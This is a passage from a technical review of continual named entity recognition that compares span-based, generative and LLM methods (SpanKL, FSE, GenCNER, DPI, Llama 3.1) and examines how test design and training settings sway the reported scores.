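AddNER and ExtendNER did not differ significantly in the original tests. On the harder Few-NERD, where each of eight steps teaches between six and twelve types, AddNER finished at 59.32 and ExtendNER at 56.16. Zhang and colleagues list these scores in their 2026 paper on FSE, but they are identical to those Zhang and Chen published in 2023.

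Zhang and Chen also found a gap of almost ten points on OntoNotes, 79.03 against 69.29, when each step's training text included only sentences with the new type but the test text included all sentences. A separate O seems to matter little when there are few types and the text is favourable, and a lot otherwise.

They object that AddNER has one O per step rather than one per type, which they expect to cause conflicts when a step teaches several types. This is less of a problem than it sounds. If step 1 teaches PER and ORG, the first layer's O means "neither a person nor an organisation", and that stays true of "Paris" after step 2 adds LOC. PER and ORG do compete inside the layer, but the annotators marked both in the same text, so the layer learns to choose between them from text labelled for both.

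### SpanKL: scoring every stretch of text

SpanKL, the method of Zhang and Chen, predicts separately for each entity type whether each span (unbroken run of words) in a sentence is an entity of that type. It does not use word tags or the O label. A sentence of $n$ words has $n(n+1)/2$ spans, so "Marie Curie worked in Paris" has 15, ranging from single words to the whole sentence.

With two types, PER and LOC, the model makes 30 yes-or-no decisions on this sentence. The correct answer is yes for two of them, "Marie Curie" as a person and "Paris" as a location, and no for the other 28. At step 2 the annotators supply the answers for the 15 LOC decisions, and the old model supplies probabilities for the 15 PER decisions.

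The score depends on the first and last words of the span. Each type has its own two small layers, one that turns the encoder's features for the first word into 50 numbers and one that does the same for the last word, so adding a type requires only two more small layers. The score is the inner product of the two lists divided by $\sqrt{50}$. If the inner product for "Marie Curie" and PER is 14, the score is 1.98 and the probability is 0.88.

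New types train with cross-entropy on each yes-or-no answer. Old types train with the KL divergence between two such answers, one from the old model ($p$) and one from the new ($q$):

$$\mathcal{L}_{KD} = \sum_{\text{spans, old types}} \left[\, p \log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \,\right]$$

If the old model gives "Marie Curie" a probability of 0.90 for PER and training has lowered the new model's to 0.72, the loss is 0.10, and its gradient of −0.18 pushes the new model's probability back up. Each model has one probability for PER, so the two can be compared directly even though the new model has more labels.

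The table shows macro-F1 on a random split, with the same large version of BERT for all three methods.

| Method | OntoNotes, step 1 | OntoNotes, step 6 | Few-NERD, step 1 | Few-NERD, step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtendNER | 82.79 | 84.96 | 64.06 | 56.16 |
| AddNER | 82.52 | 85.03 | 64.01 | 59.32 |
| SpanKL | 85.60 | 88.98 | 67.81 | 62.15 |

SpanKL finishes well ahead, but independent detectors may not be the reason. Each OntoNotes step adds a single type, so AddNER already has a separate O for every type and is as independent between steps as SpanKL. Zhang and Chen acknowledge this and credit the rest of the lead to scoring whole spans with separate layers for each type. On Few-NERD, SpanKL's lead over AddNER shrank from 3.8 points after the first step to 2.8 after the last, so much of the lead probably comes from SpanKL being a better recogniser. Zhang and Chen ran no ablation, so the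 effects of the spans, the sigmoids and the extra layers can't be separated.

### SKD-NER: learning how hard to distil

SpanKL distils with the same strength for every sentence. *SKD-NER* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) keeps the span design and adds reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. For each training sentence, the agent uses the span scores, the old model's predictions and the new model's loss on the new types to choose whether to keep the default distillation temperature and weight or adjust both. After each batch, it receives a reward that combines the model's training losses with its accuracy on development data.

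The idea is sensible because an old model's predictions are more reliable on some sentences than on others. However, the printed formula caps the distillation weight at 0.1 although the starting weight is 1, so 0.1 was probably meant as a minimum. The validation data are also labelled only for the new types. If the reward is computed on those data, it does not measure whether the model keeps the old types.

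Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system in turn. The table gives macro-F1.

| Version | OntoNotes, step 6 | Few-NERD, step 1 | Few-NERD, step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SKD-NER | 88.17 | 72.09 | 67.14 |
| Fixed distillation settings | 85.38 | 67.76 | 64.07 |
| Word tags instead of spans | 84.43 | 68.63 | 62.89 |
| Neither spans nor reinforcement learning | 82.67 | 64.05 | 57.02 |

Replacing spans with word tags lowers the score by about 4 points on both datasets, which gives some support to the view that spans themselves help. Reinforcement learning appears to add about 3 points. But on Few-NERD it adds 4.3 points after step 1, when there is no old model to distil from and nothing for the agent to adjust. This is more than it adds by the end, so better distillation cannot be the main explanation for the gain.

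SKD-NER's advantage over SpanKL is also uncertain. In their own tests, Chen and colleagues put SKD-NER at 88.17 and SpanKL at 88.12 on OntoNotes, and at 67.14 and 62.04 on Few-NERD. They reported 92.36 after the third OntoNotes step, above the 88.64 that Zhang and Chen measured for a span model trained jointly on all the data up to that point, which suggests that the tests differed. In a 2026 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, SKD-NER scored 88.92 on OntoNotes and SpanKL 88.98, while on Few-NERD they scored 62.42 and 62.15, which reduces SKD-NER's lead there from 5 points to 0.3.

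### FSE: sharing what makes a span implausible

A drawback of separate detectors is that each new one has to learn from scratch what an entity looks like. A detector trained to find persons has learned to reject "Curie worked" as a span, and the location detector has to learn this again. FSE, by Zhang and colleagues, shares this knowledge through a small module called the fast expert. The SpanKL-style detectors, one per type, form the slow expert.

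The fast expert scores the link between each pair of neighbouring words, so a five-word sentence has only four links. The links inside an entity should all be strong, and a span that is not an entity should contain at least one weak link. FSE combines the link scores $a_i$ within a span using a soft minimum:

$$f = -\tau \log \sum_i e^{-a_i/\tau}, \qquad \tau = 0.1$$

With such a small $\tau$, the result is close to the weakest link's score, but training can still adjust the other links. Suppose the link between "Marie" and "Curie" scores 3 and the one between "Curie" and "worked" scores −4. "Marie Curie" then gets a fast score of 3, or 0.95 after the sigmoid. "Marie Curie worked" gets −4, or 0.02, and so does roughly every other span that crosses the weak link, so one weak link can rule out many spans.

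The last stage combines the fast probability $x$ with each detector's own probability $y$ by the harmonic mean, $2xy/(x+y)$. If the person detector gives "Marie Curie" 0.90, the combined probability is 0.93. If it mistakenly gives "Marie Curie worked" 0.70, the combined probability is 0.04. A span can score above 0.5 only if both probabilities are above one third. Single words have no links, so FSE uses only the detector's probability for them.

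Sharing the links brings back some of the old ambiguity. When step 1 annotates only persons, "New York" is a negative example, and training can reject it by weakening the link between "New" and "York". But the annotation rules out only a person, while the shared link is meant to show whether the words could form an entity of any type. Detecting "New York" as a location at step 2 requires a strong link. The detectors can reduce this problem by rejecting spans themselves, and the ablation suggests that the harm is smaller than the benefit of sharing.

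FSE also skips some of the negative spans in training, with long ones skipped most often. The probability of keeping a negative span of $\ell$ words is

$$P(\ell) = 0.95\,\sigma(11 - 0.8\ell) + 0.05$$

The value is 0.95 for ten words, 0.31 for fifteen and 0.06 for twenty. FSE always keeps entities and the spans inside them. The same rule applies to distillation, where a span counts as negative if the old model scores it below 0.5.

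The ablation by Zhang and colleagues gives macro-F1 after the last step and the speed of training.

| Version | OntoNotes | Few-NERD | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FSE | 89.23 | 63.69 | 11.70 |
| New link scorer at each step | 89.02 | 63.43 | 11.19 |
| No link scorer | 88.77 | 62.95 | 12.56 |
| No sampling of negative spans | 89.00 | 63.46 | 9.36 |
| No link scorer, and no spans over ten words | 86.67 | 57.46 | 12.84 |

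The differences are small but probably real, since the standard deviations are between 0.06 and 0.14. The link scorer adds 0.46 points on OntoNotes and 0.74 on Few-NERD, and sharing it between steps accounts for 0.21 and 0.26 of those gains. Sampling adds about as much as sharing and makes training a quarter faster. Limiting spans to ten words does much more harm, lowering the score by up to 6 points. The researchers attribute this to lost flexibility with long entities, but 6 points seems a lot when entities of more than ten words are presumably rare.

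FSE beats SpanKL on OntoNotes by a quarter of a point, 89.23 to 88.98, but the two systems use different encoders. SpanKL's scores match those from 2023, which used the large version of BERT, whereas FSE uses the smaller version with an extra recurrent layer on top. FSE also ends 0.84 points below its own joint-training score, compared with 0.76 for SpanKL, so there is no sign that FSE forgets less on this dataset.

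FSE does better on Few-NERD, where it started 1.2 points below SpanKL and finished 1.5 above. About half of that final lead remains when the link scorer is removed, so part of it must come from the encoder or the sampling. Switching from SpanKL to FSE would gain little for a handful of types and perhaps a point or so for dozens.

### What separate detectors leave unsolved

The detectors still share one encoder, so when the location detector learns that "Curie" is not a location, training changes the features of "Curie" as well as the detector. For simple linear detectors with weights $w_{LOC}$ and $w_{PER}$ and learning rate $\eta$, a LOC probability of 0.20 moves the features by $-0.20\,\eta\,w_{LOC}$, which changes the PER score by $-0.20\,\eta\,(w_{PER} \cdot w_{LOC})$. Both detectors probably respond to the same signs of a name, such as capital letters, so the product is likely to be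 positive, which would lower the PER score slightly.

Small changes of this kind add up. Monaikul and colleagues gave each of two types its own output layer, froze the old layer and trained without distillation, and F1 on the first type still collapsed. Separate detectors are therefore not enough on their own to prevent forgetting.

Freezing the encoder, as Liu and Huang did, avoids the problem but lowers the score. Their separate classifiers reached a micro-F1 of 68.9 on Few-NERD, against 78.8 for joint training that could also change the encoder. When they let the encoder train during the steps and replayed 20 stored examples per type, the score fell to 47.1, though this version was already 5.5 points behind after step 1. The same change raised the final score from 71.9 to 76.1 when the model was given the entities and only had to choose their types. Liu and Huang suspect that the changing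 meaning of O caused the drop. If so, it can damage the encoder even when the classifiers are separate.

SpanKL and FSE train the encoder and rely on distillation to limit how much it changes, so they need old entities in the new text and copy the old model's mistakes. Separate detectors also make one kind of mistake harder to correct. Suppose the old model gives the city of Washington a 0.70 probability of being PER, and the new annotation marks it LOC. In ExtendNER, the cross-entropy on LOC lowers the PER probability. In SpanKL, the annotation trains only the location detector, while distillation keeps training the person detector towards 0.70.

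The two detectors may then both answer yes, so the system needs a rule for choosing between them. SpanKL and FSE keep the span with the highest score and discard any that overlap it. This works if the scores are comparable, but the detectors were trained at different steps on different text, so one may give higher scores for reasons unrelated to the word. The rule also has to settle overlaps within a type, such as "Curie" and "Marie Curie".

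The correct answer for nearly every detector is no. A sentence of 25 words has 325 spans, so with Few-NERD's 66 types the model makes 21,450 decisions about it, of which perhaps two or three should be yes. FSE's sampling keeps about 251 of the 325 spans, which removes less than a quarter of the negatives and leaves the imbalance almost as severe.

Unlike a softmax, which assigns only one label, independent detectors can both return yes for the same name. When a labeller trained on "person" later learns "director", the two annotations therefore no longer conflict. But the rule of keeping only the highest-scoring span would discard one of the two labels.

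## Models that write entities out as text, and large language models

Word taggers and span detectors gain outputs with every new label type. A generative model instead writes its answer as text. For "Marie Curie worked in Paris", it might write "person: Marie Curie; location: Paris". The word "location" is already in its vocabulary, so the model can learn locations at step 2 without a new output unit. It also needs no O label, because it leaves out words that aren't entities.

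The conflict between steps also occurs in models that write entities out as text, but in another form. If the step-2 annotators mark only locations, the training answer is "location: Paris", and the model learns to leave out Marie Curie.

### GenCNER: answers made of positions

*GenCNER* represents each entity by its start word, end word and type. It uses BART-large, a pre-trained network whose encoder reads the sentence and whose decoder writes the answer one number at a time. In the five-word Curie sentence, 0 to 4 stand for the words, 5 for PER and, from step 2, 6 for LOC. The complete answer is 0 1 5 4 4 6, which means "Marie" to "Curie", PER, then "Paris" to "Paris", LOC.

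The decoder chooses each item with a pointer network, which scores the words of the input instead of a fixed vocabulary. It takes the inner product of the decoder's current state $d_t$ with the features $h_i$ of each of the $n$ words and the embedding $e_c$ of each of the $K$ types:

$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(h_1 \cdot d_t, \dots, h_n \cdot d_t,\; e_1 \cdot d_t, \dots, e_K \cdot d_t)$$

GenCNER represents each new type as a special token with its own embedding, so it adds one output per type, and the types still compete in a softmax.

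From step 2 on, the training target consists of the old model's predictions, filtered by confidence, followed by the annotated entities. The researchers write that the shift of the O label no longer exists in their framework. That overstates the case, because without these pseudo-labels the target would lose "0 1 5" and contain only "4 4 6".

The table compares GenCNER's macro-F1 with that of SpanKL, Zhang and Chen's span detector, on randomly split text and on text filtered for each step's new type.

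| Test | Method | After step 1 | After the last step | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes, random split | GenCNER | 86.37 | 89.95 | 90.57 |
| OntoNotes, random split | SpanKL | 85.60 | 88.98 | 89.74 |
| OntoNotes, filtered | GenCNER | 92.79 | 88.76 | 92.23 |
| OntoNotes, filtered | SpanKL | 92.37 | 88.07 | 91.90 |
| Few-NERD, random split | GenCNER | 68.27 | 62.96 | 66.31 |
| Few-NERD, random split | SpanKL | 67.81 | 62.15 | 65.76 |

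GenCNER finishes 0.7 to 1.0 points ahead, but it already led by 0.4 to 0.8 points after step 1, before any forgetting could occur, so less forgetting explains at most 0.2 to 0.35 points of the final lead. FSE, the detector with a shared link scorer, used a smaller encoder and finished 0.7 points below GenCNER on OntoNotes and 0.7 above it on Few-NERD.

The order of the three items matters a little. Writing the type last gave 89.95 on OntoNotes and writing it first gave 89.63, perhaps because the model can classify a name better once it has decided where the name starts and ends. Writing one item at a time makes GenCNER slower to train and use than the other methods.

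### A frozen model with a growing prefix

*Dynamic Prefix as Instructor for Incremental Named Entity Recognition* (Wu, Hua and colleagues, 2025) presents DPI, a method that leaves the language model's own weights unchanged. DPI uses T5-base, a text-to-text network with about 220 million weights. Its input is an instruction, a list of the types learned so far and the sentence, and its output is text such as "person: Adrian Ilie".

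DPI trains only a prefix, a short set of vectors inserted at every layer. Each word can attend to these vectors as if they were extra words. Each step adds a new prefix of about 0.1% of the model's size, and the earlier prefixes stay frozen.

Each prefix in DPI belongs to a step, which may teach several types. DPI uses every prefix learned so far for every sentence, and the input lists every type, so the model does not have to guess which step an entity's type came from before it can answer.

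Freezing the old prefixes does not fully isolate them. Attention weights add up to 1, so if a new prefix receives 20% of a word's attention, the word's attention to everything else, including the old prefixes, shrinks by a fifth. DPI therefore adds pseudo-labels, the self-entropy loss that RDP also uses, and a similarity loss that pushes a new prefix away from old ones whose types have similar definitions. Wu's group removed these parts in turn and measured micro-F1 averaged over the steps.

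| Version | CoNLL-2003, one type per step | I2B2, eight types then two per step |
|---|---|---|
| Full DPI | 81.63 | 79.38 |
| Without the similarity loss | 81.19 | 78.58 |
| Without the self-entropy loss | 80.96 | 74.80 |
| One fixed-size prefix, retrained at each step | 76.48 | 72.64 |
| Without pseudo-labels | 59.45 | 57.03 |

Pseudo-labels add 22 points on both datasets, three to four times as much as the growing prefix, which is good evidence that writing entities out as text does not remove the O problem. Freezing the model does not prevent forgetting either. When the researchers trained a prefix with no protection, micro-F1 on CoNLL-2003 fell from 86.14 to 35.83 at the second step, although 99.9% of the weights had not changed.

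DPI's lead was clearest on I2B2, where it scored 72.08 after the last step, compared with 59.58 for CFNER and 53.36 for RDP. The three had started within about two points of one another. On OntoNotes, DPI finished 1.2 points ahead of RDP, almost the same as its lead after step 1.

It also performs better when data are scarce, averaging 58.36 with a tenth of the CoNLL-2003 training data, against 44.74 for RDP. T5-base has twice as many weights as the BERT model used in the other methods, so the design may not account for the whole difference.

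### Llama 3.1, fine-tuned one step at a time

In a 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues compared FSE with large language models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, on the same steps using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The training prompt listed only the current step's types, while the test prompt listed every type so far. In a second test, they asked about one step's types at a time and merged the answers. They also prompted the August 2025 version of GPT-5 without training it. The table gives macro-F1 on OntoNotes.

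| Model | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one prompt for all types | 78.30 | 65.15 | 36.62 | 25.17 | 9.10 | 14.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, one prompt per step | 78.30 | 76.67 | 84.93 | 81.73 | 75.25 | 74.58 |
| GPT-5, prompted only | 61.21 | 69.53 | 73.88 | 69.76 | 65.31 | 67.23 |
| FSE | 85.70 | 88.93 | 88.81 | 88.98 | 89.02 | 89.23 |

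The two Llama rows come from the same weights, so lost knowledge cannot explain the 60-point gap between them after step 6. Llama had trained only on prompts that named one type, so the first row mostly measures the effect of an unfamiliar prompt that names six.

Naming the type in the prompt also makes the annotation correct. If the prompt is "which locations are in this sentence?", an answer that omits Marie Curie is correct, just as "no" is correct for a separate location detector. The forgetting that remains in the second row should therefore come mainly from changes in the weights.

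That loss looks modest on OntoNotes. The standard six type orders each begin with a different type, so if Zhang's group used them, the 78.30 after step 1 and the 74.58 after step 6 are averages over the same six types, under the same kind of prompt. In that case, the later training lowered the score by about 4 points overall, or 10 from the peak at step 3.

On Few-NERD, Llama's score fell from 73.58 to 13.03 over the eight steps, and asking about one step's types at a time raised it only to 35.57. Zhang and colleagues attribute the language models' weak results to long type lists, type names the models may not understand, and answers their program could not parse.

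Real forgetting is a more likely cause of the second figure than these reasons. A prompt for one step names at most a dozen types, and Llama beat FSE by 7 points after step 1 with a prompt of that length. Merging may also do some harm, because a model asked only about buildings could label a company as a building when it would otherwise have labelled it as an organisation.

### Knowledge lost or knowledge hidden

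Studies of other tasks have also found that a fine-tuned model can retain information that it no longer produces. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a model on biographies of invented people and trained it to answer questions about them. They then fine-tuned it on questions about new people, and accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps.

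To test whether the model had lost the old facts, they briefly retrained it on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half, where accuracy returned to 96%. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the model must still have stored those answers. Keeping the bottom layers fixed during the new training raised accuracy from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried that used no stored data, including weight penalties and generated replay, reached at most 22%.

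Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, worked out a mechanism. In their simple model, the inputs for all facts share a common component of strength $\alpha$. Training on new facts then moves the internal state $h_{old}$ of every old fact at the same rate:

$$\dot{h}_{old} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_{new}$$

Here $\bar{\delta}_{new}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. If the new answers are spread over the whole vocabulary, the errors mostly cancel. If they all lie in one region, the errors add up and push every old fact towards that region. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, so subtracting the common shift recovers them. A slower drift that differs from fact to fact does permanent damage.

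In a test on OLMo 2 1B, a small open language model, recall of known facts collapsed when the model was fine-tuned on new ones. When the new facts gave random employers and cities for invented people, recall of the old facts recovered as training went on, because a shift common to the new facts could not help the model tell one new answer from another. When the new facts were about real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer, recall never recovered. In both cases, removing a single direction from each weight matrix's update restored recall of most of the old facts.

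A labelling step that teaches one type may resemble the second case. Every answer has the same type, and a place name usually looks like a place name, so the common shift stays useful throughout training. If so, more training on the new type would not restore the old ones, which is consistent with the fall to 14.74. However, the evidence is about facts rather than labels and covers only one pre-trained model.

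The remedies from earlier sections are harder to apply to models of this size. *MSSR* (2026) favours replay on practical grounds, because distillation requires extra computation and storage, and weight penalties need an importance estimate for each of billions of weights. However, in *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), large robot-control models forgot little when fine-tuned on one task after another with reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to a combination of factors, including the large pre-trained model, and forgetting returned when they removed any one of them.

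### A falling score without any training

GPT-5's score on Few-NERD fell from 59.04 after step 1 to 47.92 after step 8 because the test changed. Its weights were identical at every step, so the drop was not forgetting, although it looks like it in a table of continual-learning results. The prompt named at most a dozen types at step 1 and all 66 by step 8, including similar ones such as "company" and "media/newspaper". A model that has never trained on the dataset can only use the names to tell them apart.

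A model can do better with a longer list of types. On OntoNotes, assuming Zhang's group again used the standard orders, GPT-5 averaged 61.21 when asked for each of the six types alone and 67.23 when asked for all six together. Listing the alternatives probably helped, for example by offering a better label for "Paris" than organisation.

Annotation rules are another source of error. Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, found that 38% of the mistakes a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B made on CoNLL-2003 were wrong entity types. For example, the model labelled "Permian" in "Permian cash prices" as a location, which is sensible, but the dataset's rules label words derived from names as "miscellaneous".

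### Results from newer models

Results from models newer than GPT-5 have not settled whether prompting can replace training. Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli tested nine large models on seven types of legal reference in *IntLawNER* (September 2026). Given a glossary of the types and five worked examples, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a micro-F1 of 87.3 and GPT-5.5 reached 86.1. XLM-RoBERTa-large, an encoder fine-tuned on the dataset, scored 84.9.

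Without the examples, Opus 4.6 scored 79.3. With them, its F1 on non-binding instruments such as declarations rose from 17.5 to 70.8, so it had mostly lacked the dataset's definition of that type. The comparison favours Opus 4.6 somewhat, because the same model drafted the annotations and human reviewers accepted 89.6% of them unchanged.

Prompting alone did less well in other tests. On German text, *NER-D* (November 2026) reports an average F1 of 50.4 for GPT-5.4 mini and 50.7 for the open model Gemma 4 12B. On OntoNotes, *DiZiNER* (April 2026) reports a score of 63.8 for GPT-5 mini.

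Fine-tuning on all types at once works much better. In January 2026, Zhan and colleagues reported 91.28 micro-F1 for Llama 3.1 8B on all 18 OntoNotes types, compared with 89.16 for a BERT tagger. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (November 2026), all eight fine-tuned language models with at least 13 billion parameters beat both BERT baselines.

The output format can undo that advantage. Zhan's group got the 91.28 by having Llama mark entities inside a copy of the sentence. The same model scored 53.31 when it had to give each entity's position as a character count. GenCNER avoids this problem because its decoder points to a word instead of counting characters.

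One round of such fine-tuning did little harm to Llama's other abilities. Its score fell from 68.76 to 67.08 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 84.69 to 80.36 on grade-school mathematics.

Another design takes the list of types as input, so it needs no update when the list grows. In *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained CALON, an encoder with 0.6 billion weights, on 84 sources that annotate different types. When a source may have left a type unmarked, they recorded that type as unknown instead of absent and skipped every unlabelled span in that text during training. An unlabelled "Curie" would therefore never become a false example of O.

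Adding a new type then requires only a name and a description, and cannot reduce accuracy on old types. On datasets it had seen no labelled examples from, CALON averaged 67.8 across five specialist domains and 58.5 across three collections of personal details, which is too low for removing patients' names from medical records without further training.

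## How the design of the test decides which method looks good

ExtendNER, which copies the old model's probabilities on every token marked O, has a macro-F1 of 84.96 on OntoNotes in one line of papers and 32.84 in another. Zhang and Chen got the first figure by teaching it the six most frequent types with a random split and scoring it after the last step. Zheng and colleagues got the second by teaching it all 18 types, one at a time, with a greedy split and averaging its scores over all the steps. The first result is only 4 points below joint training of the same model, while the second looks like a failure.

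The two experiments differ in at least eight ways, and researchers have varied only some of them separately.

| Setting | The 84.96 result | The 32.84 result | Varied separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division of sentences | Random | Greedy | Yes, for CFNER |
| Label types | 6 most frequent | All 18 | No |
| Steps | 6 | 18 | Only together with types per step |
| Learning rate for BERT | 0.00005 | 0.0004 | No |
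| Batch size | 32 | 8 | No |
| Encoder | Large BERT | Smaller BERT | Yes, for SPT |
| Score | After the last step | Average over steps | Follows from step-by-step scores |
| Order of types | Six orders, averaged | Alphabetical | Yes, for SpanKL, SPT and CPFD |

The choice of encoder matters least. When Zhang and colleagues switched to BERT-large in their I2B2 test of SPT, a method that merges old and new weights, macro-F1 rose from 70.13 to 71.80.

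### The greedy split and the old entities it leaves

Zheng's group argue that in practice most sentences collected for a new type will contain that type. A random split does not produce such data. Dropping every sentence without an entity would, but the steps would then differ greatly in size. The group's algorithm instead gives each step a quota of sentences proportional to the number of types it introduces. It then assigns each sentence to the step that introduces the sentence's rarest type, until that step's quota is full.

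Suppose three steps teach persons, locations and organisations, and organisations are the rarest. The sentence "Marie Curie worked at the Sorbonne in Paris" then goes to the organisation step, where "Marie Curie" has no label. Frequent old types therefore keep appearing in the text for rarer ones, which gives distillation examples to use. Distillation helps less with a rare type, because nearly all of that type's sentences go to its own step. If "language" is an early type, later steps will contain almost no languages for the old model to find, yet macro-F1 gives languages as much weight as persons.

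Zheng and colleagues did not test how much this matters. The greedy split clearly leaves some old entities, since pseudo-labels add 7 to 14 points in these tests and could not do so without them.

For Learn-and-Review, Xia's group instead gave each step every sentence that contains its new type. This may leave more old entities in a step than a random split does. With six steps, a random split gives each step a sixth of the sentences that mention a person. Filtering gives the location step every sentence that mentions both a person and a location, which is more if over a sixth of the sentences that mention a person also mention a location.

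Zhang and Chen's results for ExtendNER show a larger side effect of filtering. They built both the training text and the test text in two ways.

| Training text | Test text | After step 1 | After step 6 | Joint training, step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | All sentences | 82.79 | 84.96 | 89.19 |
| Random split | Only sentences with a learned type | 84.81 | 86.00 | 89.88 |
| Filtered | All sentences | 69.90 | 69.29 | 81.28 |
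| Filtered | Only sentences with a learned type | 90.62 | 81.37 | 90.10 |

After step 1, the last two rows describe the same trained model, yet its scores differ by 21 points before any forgetting can occur. Both test sets contain the same true entities, so the difference comes entirely from false entities the model predicts in sentences that have none. If precision and recall are both 0.906 on the smaller test set, the model must predict about 590 more false entities on the full test set for every 1,000 true ones. It had never trained on a sentence without an entity, so it had not learned to predict none.

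### Whether a cut-up dataset resembles a real update

The greedy split resembles real updates in that the new text contains many examples of the new type. But every part comes from the same sources, and one team annotated all the types under one set of rules. A company that adds a type would probably collect text from a new product or a new group of users. The equal quotas are also artificial, because the step for a rare type has to be filled with sentences that do not contain it.

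*Towards Realistic Single-Task Continuous Learning Research for NER* (2021) divides a dataset about computer programming into five episodes by date. It also samples episodes with uneven mixes of label types, modelled on the researchers' experience with a confidential industrial dataset. But the list of types stays the same throughout, so the test covers changes in the text but not new label types.

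Ma and colleagues object that CoNLL-2003 has only four types, which allows four steps of one type each, whereas a real update might add a whole family of product types at once. They therefore divide Few-NERD's 66 types into eleven steps of six, but all the steps still draw on one collection of Wikipedia text.

Splitting a dataset also leaves to chance whether a new label type resembles an old one, as phone numbers resembled parts of spoken addresses in the French labeller.

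### Too little data, or too high a learning rate

Zheng's group ran CFNER, their extension of ExtendNER, with both splits and changed nothing else.

| Dataset | Greedy split, micro-F1 | Random split, micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 58.94 | 16.12 |
| I2B2 | 62.73 | 17.43 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 80.91 | 12.75 |

Zheng's group blame the low scores on a shortage of entities, and that shortage does exist on OntoNotes. They count about 104,000 entities of 18 types, so a random eighteenth of the text holds about 5,800, and only about 320 of those belong to an average type. The six-type tests provide far more examples, since Monaikul and colleagues count 107,169 training entities for their six types, which leaves about 3,000 with labels at an average step. The two groups must use different versions of OntoNotes, because Monaikul's six types have more entities in the training text alone than Zheng's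 18 types have in total.

The explanation does not work for CoNLL-2003. Monaikul's group also divided that dataset at random, which left roughly 1,460 labelled entities per step. Their ExtendNER scored 83.77 after the first step and improved from there. CFNER scored 12.75 on the same four types with the same kind of split. The measures differ (one is macro-F1, the other micro-F1 averaged over steps), but that cannot explain a 70-point gap.

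The learning rate is a more likely cause. Zheng's group used 0.0004, eight times the 0.00005 that Monaikul's group used, which is also the highest rate that BERT's developers recommended for fine-tuning. Zheng's group also used batches of 8 sentences instead of 32, so the model made four times as many updates in each pass through the data. Large, frequent updates on text labelled almost entirely O could easily push a labeller into predicting O everywhere. The greedy split might then help mainly by making training at this rate more stable.

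Neither group tested this. Running CFNER on the random split with Monaikul's learning rate and batch size would settle it and take little compute. If the score rose to about 80, the training settings would be the cause of the poor results with the random split, and they might also cause much of the gap between 84.96 and 32.84.

### Steps and rare types

On OntoNotes, ExtendNER's average macro-F1 was 32.84 with 18 steps of one type each and 49.26 with nine steps of two. When the first step taught eight types, it was 49.55 with one new type per later step and 54.37 with two. Scores were higher with fewer steps, but a step that teaches two types also gets twice as many sentences, and Zheng's group trained on them for 20 passes instead of 10.

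Stronger methods depend less on the schedule. Cutting the schedule from 18 steps to nine raised ExtendNER's score by 16.4 points, but raised that of CPFD, which combines pseudo-labels with attention distillation, by only 3.6, from 54.12 to 57.75. Longer schedules therefore widen the gap between methods.

Rare types also lower the score. ExtendNER scored 32.84 in macro-F1 but 50.53 in micro-F1, which gives rare types little weight. On CoNLL-2003, whose four types are all frequent, it averaged 73.04 with the greedy split. That is still at least 10 points below Monaikul's scores on the same dataset, so rare types and a long schedule cannot explain the whole gap. Running ExtendNER on the six frequent OntoNotes types with Zheng's settings would show how much of it they explain, but neither group reports such a run.

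### Averaging over steps, and the order of types

For a method that forgets little, the final score and the average over steps are close. In Zhang and Chen's random-split test, ExtendNER's six scores average 84.26, and its final score is 84.96. When methods score close together, the choice between the two measures can still reverse their ranking. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper on FSE, a span detector with a shared link scorer, gives scores for all eight steps on Few-NERD. FSE leads after the last step with 63.69, followed by SKD-NER with 62.42 and SpanKL with 62.15. Averaged over the steps, SKD-NER leads with 63.66, followed by FSE with 63.50 and SpanKL with 63.39.

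Averaging also makes the order of types matter more. In an 18-step run, the first type counts in every step's score and makes up the whole of the first one. If $F_{j,t}$ is the F1 of the type learned at step $j$, measured after step $t$, the average is

$$\frac{1}{18}\sum_{t=1}^{18}\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}F_{j,t}$$

The first type's total weight is $\frac{1}{18}\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{18}\right)$, or 19%, and the last type's is 0.3%. When the OntoNotes types are learned in alphabetical order, cardinal numbers therefore count 63 times as much as works of art. In the final score, both count equally.

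Researchers have varied the order of the label types in both kinds of test. Zhang and Chen plotted SpanKL's results for every order they used, and the final scores were similar whichever type came first. Zhang's group tried ten random orders of the I2B2 types with SPT and CPFD, starting with eight types and adding two per step. SPT scored higher than CPFD and varied less. Neither experiment covers the weaker methods or the long schedules, where the order probably matters most.

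### The methods side by side

The first table gives macro-F1 after the last step on the random split. OntoNotes has six steps of one type each, and Few-NERD has eight steps of six to twelve types each. The "gap" columns show how far each method falls below joint training of the same design, if researchers measured it. The scores for *GenCNER* come from its own paper, and the others come from the FSE paper.

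| Method | OntoNotes | Gap | Few-NERD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 23.64 | – | 7.21 | – |
| Learn-and-Review | 84.42 | – | 57.02 | – |
| ExtendNER | 84.96 | 4.23 | 56.16 | 7.16 |
| AddNER | 85.03 | 4.24 | 59.32 | 4.33 |
| ExtendNER with decomposed logits | 86.85 | – | 58.82 | – |
| SKD-NER | 88.92 | – | 62.42 | – |
| SpanKL | 88.98 | 0.76 | 62.15 | 3.61 |
| FSE | 89.23 | 0.84 | 63.69 | 3.14 |
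| GenCNER | 89.95 | 0.62 | 62.96 | 3.35 |
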